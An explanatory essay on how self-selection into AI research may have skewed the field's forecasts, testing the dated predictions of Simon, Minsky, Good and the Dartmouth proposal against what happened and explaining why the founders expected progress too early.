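# Self-selected believers in the history of AI: how well did they forecast their own field?

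## How can a field come to consist of believers, and what does that do to its forecasts?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to make machines do work that takes intelligence when people do it. For most of the field's history, nobody knew whether its larger aims were achievable, and the people who knew the subject best had staked their careers on the belief that they were. This is often true of young fields, because someone who thinks a research programme is hopeless rarely spends a working life on it. The programme's experts are therefore mostly people who already thought well of it. This is usually called self-selection. People join or avoid a group because of what they already believe, and the group's views come to differ from those of equally informed outsiders. Two groups of AI researchers, one famous for having been wrong and the other for having been right, made their predictions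 long enough ago that anyone can now check most of them.

The founders of the field met at a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Several of them led AI research for the next generation, and they expected human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, within a few decades. It did not arrive in that time. Most of them worked in what was later called symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the late 1950s to the 1980s. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules that programmers write by hand. A medical program, for example, might contain the rule that a certain fever together with a certain blood result points to a certain infection.

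The other group worked on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, without hand-written rules. Each connection has a numerical strength. A training procedure repeatedly runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the strengths a little. The standard procedure for networks with several layers is backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers to work out how each connection should change. Connectionists, the researchers who hold that intelligence is best explained or built with such networks, spent long stretches as a minority whose colleagues thought the approach was a dead end. In 2012 a network with many layers won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training such networks, known since about 2007 as deep learning, took over most of AI in the following years.

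Both groups lived through AI winters, periods when funding for and interest in AI, or one approach to it, fell sharply after it failed to meet expectations. Winters matter to the argument because people leave during them. Historians usually place one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s into the 1990s, though neural networks also had lean years of their own.

### Who joins, who stays, whose predictions survive

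AI Impacts, a research project that collects and studies forecasts about AI, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that a person's view of when human-level AI will arrive depends only partly on knowledge of AI. It also depends on things that have little to do with that knowledge, such as a hopeful temperament or a particular reading of the history of technology. People made hopeful by these other influences are more likely to enter the field, and they remain inclined to optimism as they learn about AI. The field's forecasts are therefore earlier than those random members of the public would make after the same training. Selection can happen again when AI researchers choose whether to work on human-level systems in particular. AI Impacts put the gap between the forecasts of those who did and those of their colleagues at around two decades.

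A field can come to consist of believers even if everyone involved is rational. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, derives this result for rational experts who share the same values and starting beliefs. The experts need only see different evidence by chance and pick the field where further research looks most worthwhile, provided that research in a field looks more worthwhile to those who accept its premises. The essay's plainest example is philosophers of religion: 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. One reader objected that rational people who know each other to be rational should reach agreement by talking, which would undo the effect. The reply was that this holds only if they exchange every belief faster than they form new ones, which no real profession does. *The Quality of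 Expertise*, an article in the journal *Management Science*, reaches a similar conclusion from the decision to research a question at all. People who choose a question believe that work on it will be fruitful, so even if people judge the value of their own work correctly on average, the ones who go ahead are those who overestimated it.

After a failure, a second filter, the staying filter, sorts a field's members by whether they still believe in the approach. Suppose a field promises a result in ten years and does not deliver. Some members conclude that the approach is wrong and leave. Others conclude that the approach was sound but the computers were too slow or the money too short, so they see no reason to leave. A later poll of the field misses the people who left, so average opinion may well be as hopeful after an AI winter as before it, even if a large share of the informed people have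 changed their minds. It is hard to say how strong this filter is in practice, because people also stay when they have tenure, or when they enjoy the work and have no other trade.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons why early dates for human-level AI get into print more often than late ones. Somebody who expects it in ten years has something alarming or exciting to say, which publishers want, while somebody who expects it in a hundred years has little reason to bring it up. If ten authors write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest will mostly leave it out, so a later collector will find mostly early dates. Collectors also make mistakes. When the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass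 the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person) by 2029, one database of AI predictions recorded a prediction from Kurzweil but none from Kapor. One of the listed effects can favor either early or late dates, because people like to state views they think are unusual, and a very late date can be as unusual as a very early one. The net effect looks modest. AI Impacts compared surveys, where everybody asked tends to answer, with volunteered statements and found that the surveys' median dates were later by less than a decade, which it calls a very rough estimate.

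Memory also distorts the record in a way that a survey cannot measure. People retell the forecasts that were spectacularly wrong and the convictions that proved spectacularly right. Survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from the cases that succeeded or became famous while forgetting the others, is a particular risk in the story of neural networks. Histories of the field celebrate researchers who defended an unpopular method for thirty years and won, but leave out those who did the same for a method that never worked.

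### What the entry filter does to a date

A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that many well-informed people guess how many years remain until some goal, and that their guesses follow a log-normal distribution, so the logarithms of the guesses form a bell curve. This shape suits waiting times because people tend to disagree about them by factors (twice as long, half as long) more than by a fixed number of years. Let the median guess be 40 years and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms be 0.8. About two thirds of the guesses then lie between 18 and 89 years, a wide range but not an absurd one for a machine that nobody has built.

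Now let only the most optimistic tenth enter the field. Everyone who joins has a guess below about 14 years. The average of the lowest tenth of a bell curve lies 1.755 standard deviations below the middle, so the entrants' average logarithm is lower than the pool's by

1.755 × 0.8 = 1.40,

and their typical guess is 40 × e^(−1.40), or about 10 years. No entrant has changed their mind or reasoned badly. The field's typical forecast is a quarter of the pool's because of who walked through the door.

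The entrants' forecasts also vary far less than the pool's. The standard deviation of the logarithms of their forecasts is about 0.33, compared with 0.8 for the pool. A visitor who asked around the laboratory would hear many answers near ten years and might mistake the agreement for evidence that the forecasts are right, even though the filter alone produced it.

How far self-selection shortens the typical guess depends on how selective the field is and how much the pool disagrees. If the more optimistic half of the pool enters instead of the most optimistic tenth, the typical guess falls only to about 21 years. If the most optimistic tenth enters but the pool's standard deviation is 0.4, it falls to about 20. Self-selection should therefore distort forecasts most where informed people disagree most, as they do about distant and unprecedented goals, and rather little where evidence has already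 led everyone to the same answer.

The filter shifts the entrants' forecasts away from the pool's, but whether this damages their accuracy depends on how accurate the pool was. If the goal really takes 40 years, the pool's median is exactly right and the entrants are too early by a factor of four. If it takes 12 years, the pool's median is too late by a factor of 3.3, while the entrants are too early by a factor of only 1.2. In logarithms, the pool's error is +1.20 and the filter subtracts 1.40, leaving an error of −0.20. With these numbers, the entrants' typical guess is better, measured by ratio, whenever the true wait is shorter than about 20 years. So showing that a field consists of optimists is not enough to show that its forecasts are poor; they must also be compared with what less committed people expected and with what happened.

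### Choosing what one overrates

The example treats entry as a yes-or-no decision about one field, but researchers also choose among approaches. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that optimism follows from choosing. In his model, people hold different prior beliefs about which actions are likely to succeed, and each person picks the one that looks most promising. An action can look best because it is best or because the person has overestimated it, so people are more likely to overrate the action they choose than to underrate it.

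Suppose three approaches to a problem each have a true 30% chance of working. A newcomer's estimate for each is independently 10%, 30% or 50%, with equal likelihood, so the estimates are right on average. The newcomer then joins the approach with the highest estimate. Across the 27 possible combinations, the estimate for the chosen approach averages 43%. With six approaches to choose from, it averages 48%. With three approaches but more widely spread estimates of 0%, 30% or 60%, it averages 50%. These examples illustrate two general results in the model, which Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005) summarise in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*: overoptimism grows with the number of projects on offer and with the spread of beliefs about them. They also point out that, because everyone in the model has picked what looks best to them, each person thinks their own choice is at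 least as good as anybody else's and that the others are overestimating their chances. Under this model, we would expect two rival schools to each be convinced that the other is deluded.

Van den Steen's model also predicts that the same people will tend to credit success to their own choice of action and blame failure on outside circumstances, which bears on who stays in a field. Someone who is sure that the method was good will conclude that a bad result had some other cause. A researcher who blames slow computers for a failed project may be right, and the case of neural networks needs a close look. But the model predicts that researchers would offer this explanation whether or not it was true, so their offering it is weak evidence that it is.

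People who know how noisy their estimates are could in principle correct for this by lowering their estimate of whichever option looks best. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, an article in *Psychological Science*, reports four studies of whether people do this. Students and managers behaved as if unaware that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it, and they were too optimistic about the options they chose.

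### An experiment on entry, and its trouble

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied market entry in a laboratory experiment for *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Each player had $10 and decided, at the same time as the others, whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight entrants. Entrants ranked within that capacity shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. When there was room for two, for example, the winner got $33 and the runner-up $17. Every entrant ranked lower lost $10, so five losers were enough to reduce the entrants' total profit to zero. Players who stayed out kept their $10. Ranks were random in 12 of the 24 rounds and based on skill in the other 12. Skill was measured by puzzles in two of the eight sessions and by a quiz on sports and current events in the other six. Nobody learned their rank until all the decisions had been made.

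Players entered more often when their rank depended on skill than when it depended on chance. Excess entry was highest in the sessions whose players had known when they were recruited that their pay would depend on skill. Camerer and Lovallo attributed this to neglect of the reference group, meaning that people who sign up because they are good at quizzes forget that the others signed up for the same reason. The players' forecasts of how many others would enter were mostly accurate, so they expected competition and thought they would beat it.

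The result has not replicated well. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) noted that six of the eight original sessions had contained only men, and repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. People who had selected themselves into a session entered less often, the reverse of the original finding. The women among them accounted for the difference, since they scored lower than the men on the quiz and entered less often. In a further experiment, where the task was addition, Danková and Servátka found no effect of self-selection on entry. People who select themselves into a contest do not seem to reliably overrate their chances, and much seems to depend on the task and on who takes part.

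The interpretation is also disputed. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, argue that too many people will enter a market even when the population has no bias. In their model, each person has an imperfect estimate of their own skill, and the estimates are correct on average. People with high estimates enter, but some of them owe the high estimate to luck, and they fail. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 would-be entrepreneurs for each setting. In a market where only the top 16% could succeed, 84% of entrants failed when the estimates carried no information, and 8% failed when the correlation between estimate and true skill was 0.9. Even when the population underrated itself by nearly one standard deviation, with a correlation of 0.5, 22% of entrants to that market failed. Those who failed had overestimated themselves by more than those who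 succeeded, but in this market the successful had usually overestimated themselves too.

Hogarth and Karelaia mention the choice of research projects as a similar case. Their model also shows, as the experiment could not, that every imperfect filter both admits people who should have stayed out and turns away people who would have succeeded. Only the first mistake is visible, because nobody counts the firms that were never founded. Missed opportunities are just as invisible in most of science. Neural networks are a rare exception, because the approach that most researchers had abandoned eventually worked, so we can see what they missed.

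### Perhaps the optimists know more

People may also enter a field because they already have good reason to be optimistic about it. A student who has read the technical papers and watched a program work may have reasons for hope that outsiders lack, and will learn more after joining. If expertise explains the gap between insiders and outsiders, discounting the insiders' forecasts because of that gap would lose information. AI Impacts found that the groups' forecasts were in the order we would expect from selection, but added that expertise is hard to rule out as the explanation.

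The two accounts are compatible, and the argument from rational experts contains both. In that argument, people enter the field because they happened to see encouraging evidence. The evidence is real, so an outsider should give it some weight. But people who happened to see discouraging evidence are working on something else, and nobody asks their opinion. An outsider would want the evidence from both groups, and the field holds an unrepresentative part of it. Learning on the job could correct the imbalance, but the people whose views it corrects most are also the most likely to leave.

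Both accounts predict hopeful insiders, so telling them apart in a given case requires checking how accurate the forecasts were. If insiders are hopeful because they know more, their forecasts should be more accurate than those of informed outsiders. If they are hopeful mainly because hopeful people joined the field, the outsiders should do at least as well. The selection argument applies to forecasts based on personal judgment, and is weaker when a forecaster follows an explicit procedure that others can check. For most of the history of AI, forecasts of human-level machines have rested on judgment.

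### Four claims that a believer makes

"Believing in AI" combines several claims, and a group can be right about one and badly wrong about another. The first is that a machine could do the intellectual work people do. The second is that a particular approach will achieve this, for instance that networks which learn from examples will succeed where hand-written rules will not. This is a forecast of direction and includes no date. The third concerns the route, meaning the particular methods, discoveries or resources that will make the approach work. Someone might back neural networks for decades and still be wrong about how to train them or what was holding them back. The fourth is a forecast of timing, meaning when something will be achieved.

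The filters do not affect all four claims equally. Hardly anyone enters a field without thinking its goal possible, or joins a school without favouring its approach, so a group's near-unanimity on those two claims carries little information. Selection on timing is less direct. A person can devote a career to a goal they expect to see only in old age, or never, if the intermediate steps seem worthwhile, and such patient conviction may be good for research whatever its effect on forecasts. Still, most people would like to see the goal achieved, and the log-normal example shows how far that preference could shift a forecast date.

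The claims also differ in how easily they can be proved wrong. A forecast of timing is wrong if its date passes without the predicted event. A claim that something is possible can be proved right but hardly ever wrong, because the fact that nobody has built a machine yet doesn't show that nobody will. A forecast of direction falls somewhere between. The defenders of an approach can always ask for another ten years, and until it works or a rival succeeds first, observers can't easily tell whether they are persistent or mistaken.

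## What did the founders of AI predict, and how far off were they?

The founders made claims about what was possible, which approach would work and when, often together, but later writers have tended to quote only the dates. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, concluded that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. He also found that people commonly exaggerate some of the famous forecasts. The written record is sparse. Most early AI papers contain no dated forecast, and only five of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. The founders' reputation rests largely on the forecasts of three men, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, and colleagues who expected slower progress had less reason to write down their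 views.

### One summer at Dartmouth

In August 1955 four researchers proposed the workshop that gave the field its name. John McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky a research fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester a computer designer at IBM, and Claude Shannon the Bell Laboratories mathematician who had founded information theory. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people and two months to work on seven topics, including neural networks, language, abstraction and the role of randomness in creative thought. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every aspect of learning and intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve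 themselves. They thought "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems was possible if a carefully selected group worked on it together for a summer.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) predicted an advance on at least one problem if people worked on it together. That is more modest than its reputation for promising a thinking machine by September, and the people involved never did work together. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the Rockefeller Foundation gave only $7,500 of the $15,000 requested, and not until December, when most of the people he wanted already had plans for the summer. Some never came, and most of the others stayed briefly and at different times. Those already working on AI continued with their own approaches, and those who mainly worked on other problems did not take up AI.

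Two pieces of work grew out of the meeting. Minsky suggested that a program could use a figure to guide proofs in geometry, and by 1959 Herbert Gelernter at IBM had a program that proved geometry theorems. McCarthy borrowed the idea of processing lists of symbols from Simon's group and in 1958 began developing Lisp, a programming language that symbolic AI researchers used for decades. If these count as the significant advance, the forecast was two or three years late, though McCarthy himself called the meeting's direct scientific result meager.

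The name may have mattered more for the field's later forecasts. McCarthy and Shannon had been editing a book of papers, and Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't hint at machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian. For the workshop he chose "artificial intelligence" because he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". A name that announces a field's most ambitious aim will attract people who believe in that aim and put off people who find it embarrassing, so the name probably increased the share of believers among people entering the field.

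### Ten years to the chess championship

Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and his collaborator Allen Newell were further along than the organisers of the workshop. With the programmer J. C. Shaw they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in symbolic logic. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

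- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

In the boldest claim of the address, Simon predicted that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, but he gave no date.

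He warned the audience that successful programs of this sort were still very few. In the extracts reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, he listed the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several that knew the rudiments of chess, and a computer in Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print. Simon and Newell (1958), in their reply, *Letter to the Editor*, summed up his complaint as being that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Part of the quarrel was about whether "think" and "learn" had a definite meaning when applied to a machine. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to people, as quoted in Gigerenzer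 and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

None of the four predictions came true by 1967. The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, this was the first time a computer had defeated a reigning champion. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that Simon predicted the win but not how it would happen. He wanted to extract the rules of thumb that strong human players use and teach them to the machine. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that the project was not AI in that sense, and that the machine played "through sheer speed of calculation".

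When the theorem prediction came true depends on which proofs count. In 1976 a computer checked a very large number of cases for the four-colour theorem, but this hardly qualifies because two mathematicians had designed the proof. In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune, found an unaided proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The prediction missed by 29 years if that theorem counts as important, but few mathematicians outside the speciality would have said it did. Almost everyone would accept an unaided proof of a major open conjecture, and by that standard the prediction had come true by October 2026 at the latest. That month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working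 with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. People had posed all these problems, and Simon said "discover and prove", so a purist could still object, though mathematicians rarely withhold credit for a proof because somebody else made the conjecture.

The other two predictions are harder to date. Critics have never agreed on which computer music has considerable value. In psychology, Gigerenzer and Goldstein judge the forecast unfulfilled. They found from the reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one would expect early converts, that the centre was running no simulations of thought as late as 1969. Its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and 56 of those were spent on debugging and maintenance. At Carnegie, Simon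 tried to recruit younger psychologists to the new approach, and recalled that most of them "did not become believers". The general idea that thinking is a kind of computation spread widely from the late 1970s, when researchers got their own computers, but it is much weaker than Simon's prediction.

In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would make them again in the same position. They look good as forecasts of what computers would eventually do, and a computer had recently beaten the world chess champion. But he had given them ten years to come true, and that deadline was the part a listener in 1957 could have used to make plans.

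### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, reprinted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing "any work that a man can do". Writers who quote this line usually omit his later claim that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve responding flexibly to rough surroundings (such as operating earth-moving equipment), in some kinds of problem-solving without set procedures, and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser takes this claim as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level AI.

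The doubt seems only partly justified, because comparative advantage means that people can keep their jobs even when machines could do every one of them. Suppose a machine does ten times as much clerical work in an hour as a person does, and twice as much digging. An hour of the machine's time saves ten hours of human labour on clerical work but only two on digging, so as long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to give them the clerical work and let people dig. Simon himself separated the two claims, putting "technologically" before the one about capability and "economically" before the one about jobs. The later passage softens his prediction about workers but not his technical forecast, which was wrong in 1980 and is still not true in late 2026, when AI does a great deal of intellectual work but not all of it, and far less manual work.

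Simon's economic forecast did much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found that the essay's prediction of how people and machines would divide work holds up remarkably well. That may be partly for a reason Simon didn't intend, which is that people kept the jobs on rough ground because no machine could do them.

Simon does not seem to have expected the economy to change beyond recognition. In May 1966 he wrote to The New York Review of Books to defend the book against the economist Robert Heilbroner, and he discussed average incomes of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046. Those incomes double every twenty years, growing about 3.5% a year, which is brisk but ordinary. He also wrote that the world's problems in his own generation and the next would be problems of scarcity. This is hard to reconcile with cheap machines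 that can do anything a worker can. It suggests that he either thought such machines would stay expensive or did not take his own sentence about them as literally as his critics have.

### Minsky and the quotation in *Life*

Minsky's dates were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He died in 2016, before this had happened, but he had said only that it "may" happen, so the forecast was not strictly wrong. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

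A generation from 1967 ends somewhere between 1992 and 1997. Around the end of that period, Minsky told an interviewer that the field had not got very far towards a truly intelligent machine and had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", as quoted in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. By the mid-2020s, one could reasonably say that few compartments of intellect were closed to machines, so the first half of the forecast arguably came true about thirty years late. Whether anyone has "substantially solved" the problem is still a matter of opinion.

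A much more extreme forecast is often attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years" and would reach genius level within months after that. Minsky denied saying this. Muehlhauser found two histories of the field that say Minsky protested in writing as soon as the article appeared, and Minsky said in a later interview that the quotation was made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or badly out of context, and that Darrach described seeing the robot go from office to office though nobody had demonstrated anything to him. The article also misspells Shakey's name and gives Alan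 Turing's first name as "Ronald".

Minsky's memory is not decisive, and he had an obvious motive to disown an embarrassing forecast. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view at the time, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's version of the joke back no further than 1977. There is stronger reason to doubt the quotation because Minsky had written "within a generation" only three years earlier, and nothing obvious had happened since then to cut that to eight years. The quotation is too uncertain to count against him. The report that other researchers commonly asked for fifteen years is also too uncertain to count against them, because it too comes from Darrach.

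McCarthy's expectations are known mostly from other people's accounts. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. At a conference in 2006, McCarthy said that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

### Good's receding date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, forecast more carefully than anyone who was at Dartmouth, though he was not there himself. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within a century, which he thought likely. That puts the date at 1979, with a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he estimated that it would arrive in 1978 and cost roughly half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten. In *Speculations Concerning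 the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the century. By 1970, when he published *Some future social repercussions of computers*, his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

In 1962 Good expected the machine in 16 years, and in 1970 he expected it in 24, so his predicted date had moved back 16 years in eight. He deserves credit for revising, and for giving ranges when others gave round numbers, but his ranges were much too narrow. Even if the AI systems of the mid-2020s count as his useful artificial brain, the wait from 1959 was about 65 years, more than three times his central guess and over twice the top of his range. His margin of one and a half times either way is close to the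 spread that the entry filter left among the entrants in the worked example earlier, where agreement within the field looked like precision. But we can't tell from one man's margin whether the filter produced it.

Good's reasoning was better than his dates. In 1962 he argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken far longer to produce the lizard than to get from there to a human being, so he expected the remaining steps, to a baby and then to Newton, to be comparatively easy. In 1965 he added that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably be made ultraintelligent at double the cost. Later researchers also found that the hard part was the abilities people share with animals, but Good assumed it would take about fifteen years.

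The table lists the forecasts with dates that are checkable, at least roughly. The last column shows the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, with a plus sign if the predicted event had not happened by December 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome | Size of the miss | Actual ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: significant advance on at least one problem | Summer 1956 | No joint work; Lisp and a geometry program by 1959 | 2–3 years, if these count | Not meaningful |
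| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 30 years | 4 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 at the latest on a strict one | 29 to 59 years | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed date | Unknown | Unknown |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Unfulfilled as worded | Over 59 years | 6.9+ |
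| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet | Over 46 years | 3.3+ |
| Minsky, 1967: few compartments of intellect closed to machines | About 1992–97 | Arguably the mid-2020s | About 30 years | About 2 |
| Good, 1962: ultraintelligent machine | 1978 | Not yet | Over 48 years | 4+ |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1994, plus or minus 10 | Not yet | Over 32 years from the central date | 2.3+ |

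Where a ratio can be calculated, advances took two to seven times as long as the founders predicted. The forecasts are not independent, because the same few people made them all within fifteen years and knew each other's views.

### Why the dates were so early

In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what its four writers could have known, and did not find it reckless. Some of the four had worked with computers from the early days, and the group had a long record of building simple models of complicated problems and getting useful results. Language and abstraction looked like more problems of the same kind. Armstrong and colleagues think a dispassionate observer might well have agreed, but could also have suspected that the early successes were the easy ones. One reader of the case study thought the proposal should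 be compared with estimates for ambitious projects, which people tend to fit to the budget and the deadline.

That suspicion would have been right, because of how researchers had chosen the early tasks. They worked on logic, checkers and chess because these can be stated exactly in symbols and a program can check whether it has succeeded. Minsky acknowledged in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that most experiments dealt with such well-defined problems. The founders nevertheless took them as a fair sample of all thinking. According to a later account by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, they were convinced that anyone who found the essence of great chess would have found the core of human intellect. This idea is reasonable when applied to people, since a good chess player can also see the board, follow a conversation and find the way home, as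 every healthy person can, but a machine that plays chess may be able to do nothing else.

Search was another trap for forecasters. A program that looks for a proof or a chess move tries possible steps, then the steps that could follow each, and so on. A chess position offers about 40 moves, according to notes on early chess programs on the SWI-Prolog programming language site. Looking ahead four moves, counting each side's moves separately, means examining 40⁴ or about 2.6 million positions. Six moves means 4.1 billion, and eight means 6.6 trillion. At a thousand positions a second, these searches would take 43 minutes, 47 days and 208 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search less than two moves further in the same time, because two more moves multiply the number of positions by 1,600.

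The founders knew that exhaustive search was impractical. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search of chess at 10¹²⁰ and pointed out that better hardware alone would never cope with it. They relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the promising steps. If a heuristic could reduce 40 moves to the best three, looking eight moves ahead would mean examining only 6,561 positions, which would take seven seconds. The Logic Theorist found its proofs this way, which explains much of the excitement about it. But heuristics have to be very reliable. One that keeps the right move 95% of the time at each step will keep a whole line of eight right moves only 66% of the time. Early chess programs sometimes threw away good moves. Around 1969 programmers gave up this kind of pruning and relied on speed, and the programs then played better.

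Demonstrations on small problems hid how quickly the number of possible attempts grows with the length of a proof. With ten options at each step, a four-step proof takes at most 10,000 attempts and a twelve-step proof at most a trillion. A program that finds the four-step proof in a minute is therefore very little evidence that the twelve-step proof is within reach, though to a visitor it looks like a third of the way there. Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined a few years later, he recalled, people had found that the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

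In his paper, Minsky also doubted that any one simple hill-climbing mechanism could lead to an efficient general problem-solver, a judgment that looks odd now. A hill-climbing machine makes small changes to its settings and keeps those that improve the result. Minsky saw the method's great attraction, that the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But he thought that on hard problems most small changes would make no difference and the rest a large one, so the machine would wander without finding improvements. He was right about hand-written programs, where changing one instruction usually does nothing or breaks the program. But the connection strengths in a neural network can change smoothly, and backpropagation is a form of hill-climbing. The systems that now do much of what Minsky hoped for got most of their ability from it, though many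 also use search.

The founders also misjudged which tasks were hard. Computers already did calculations that only a few trained people could do, so seeing and understanding English, which every child can do, looked like smaller steps. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody had yet noticed what researchers later called Moravec's paradox: high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation, while perception and movement take an enormous amount. Seeing feels easy because a large part of the brain does it without our noticing. McCarthy and colleagues speculated in the Dartmouth proposal that much of thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the government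 cancelled its funding for machine translation.

Finally, the computers were far too small. The founders wrote in 1955 that present machines might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They had machines like the IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design. Its memory held 73,728 bits, enough for about 1,500 words of English. In 1961 Minsky still thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the slightly later IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than the 704 at arithmetic, by a comparison that Muehlhauser cites, and still wasn't as intelligent as a person. Moravec estimated in 1997 that imitating human behaviour would take about 10¹⁴ instructions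 a second, billions of times more than the 704 could carry out. The founders were right that they didn't know what programs to write, but the methods that eventually worked also needed far more powerful computers than anyone had in 1956.

A cautious newcomer who had read the same papers and watched the same demonstrations could have made every one of these mistakes. Belief in AI probably mattered more as a reason people worked with that evidence every day, since those who had built the Logic Theorist or taught a machine to play checkers had seen AI succeed up close and had seen very little of it fail.

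### What they got right

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal had still not been completed, but that is no longer a fair description. Machines now converse, translate and write in dozens of languages. They have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which would be difficult without forming abstractions of some sort. Self-improvement has at least begun. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the models of the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

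The founders were therefore right that a machine could do such work, which many of their contemporaries found absurd. They were less right about how it would do it. They conjectured in 1955 that people could describe each feature of intelligence precisely enough to program it, but nobody ever wrote such a description for language, which networks instead learned from examples.

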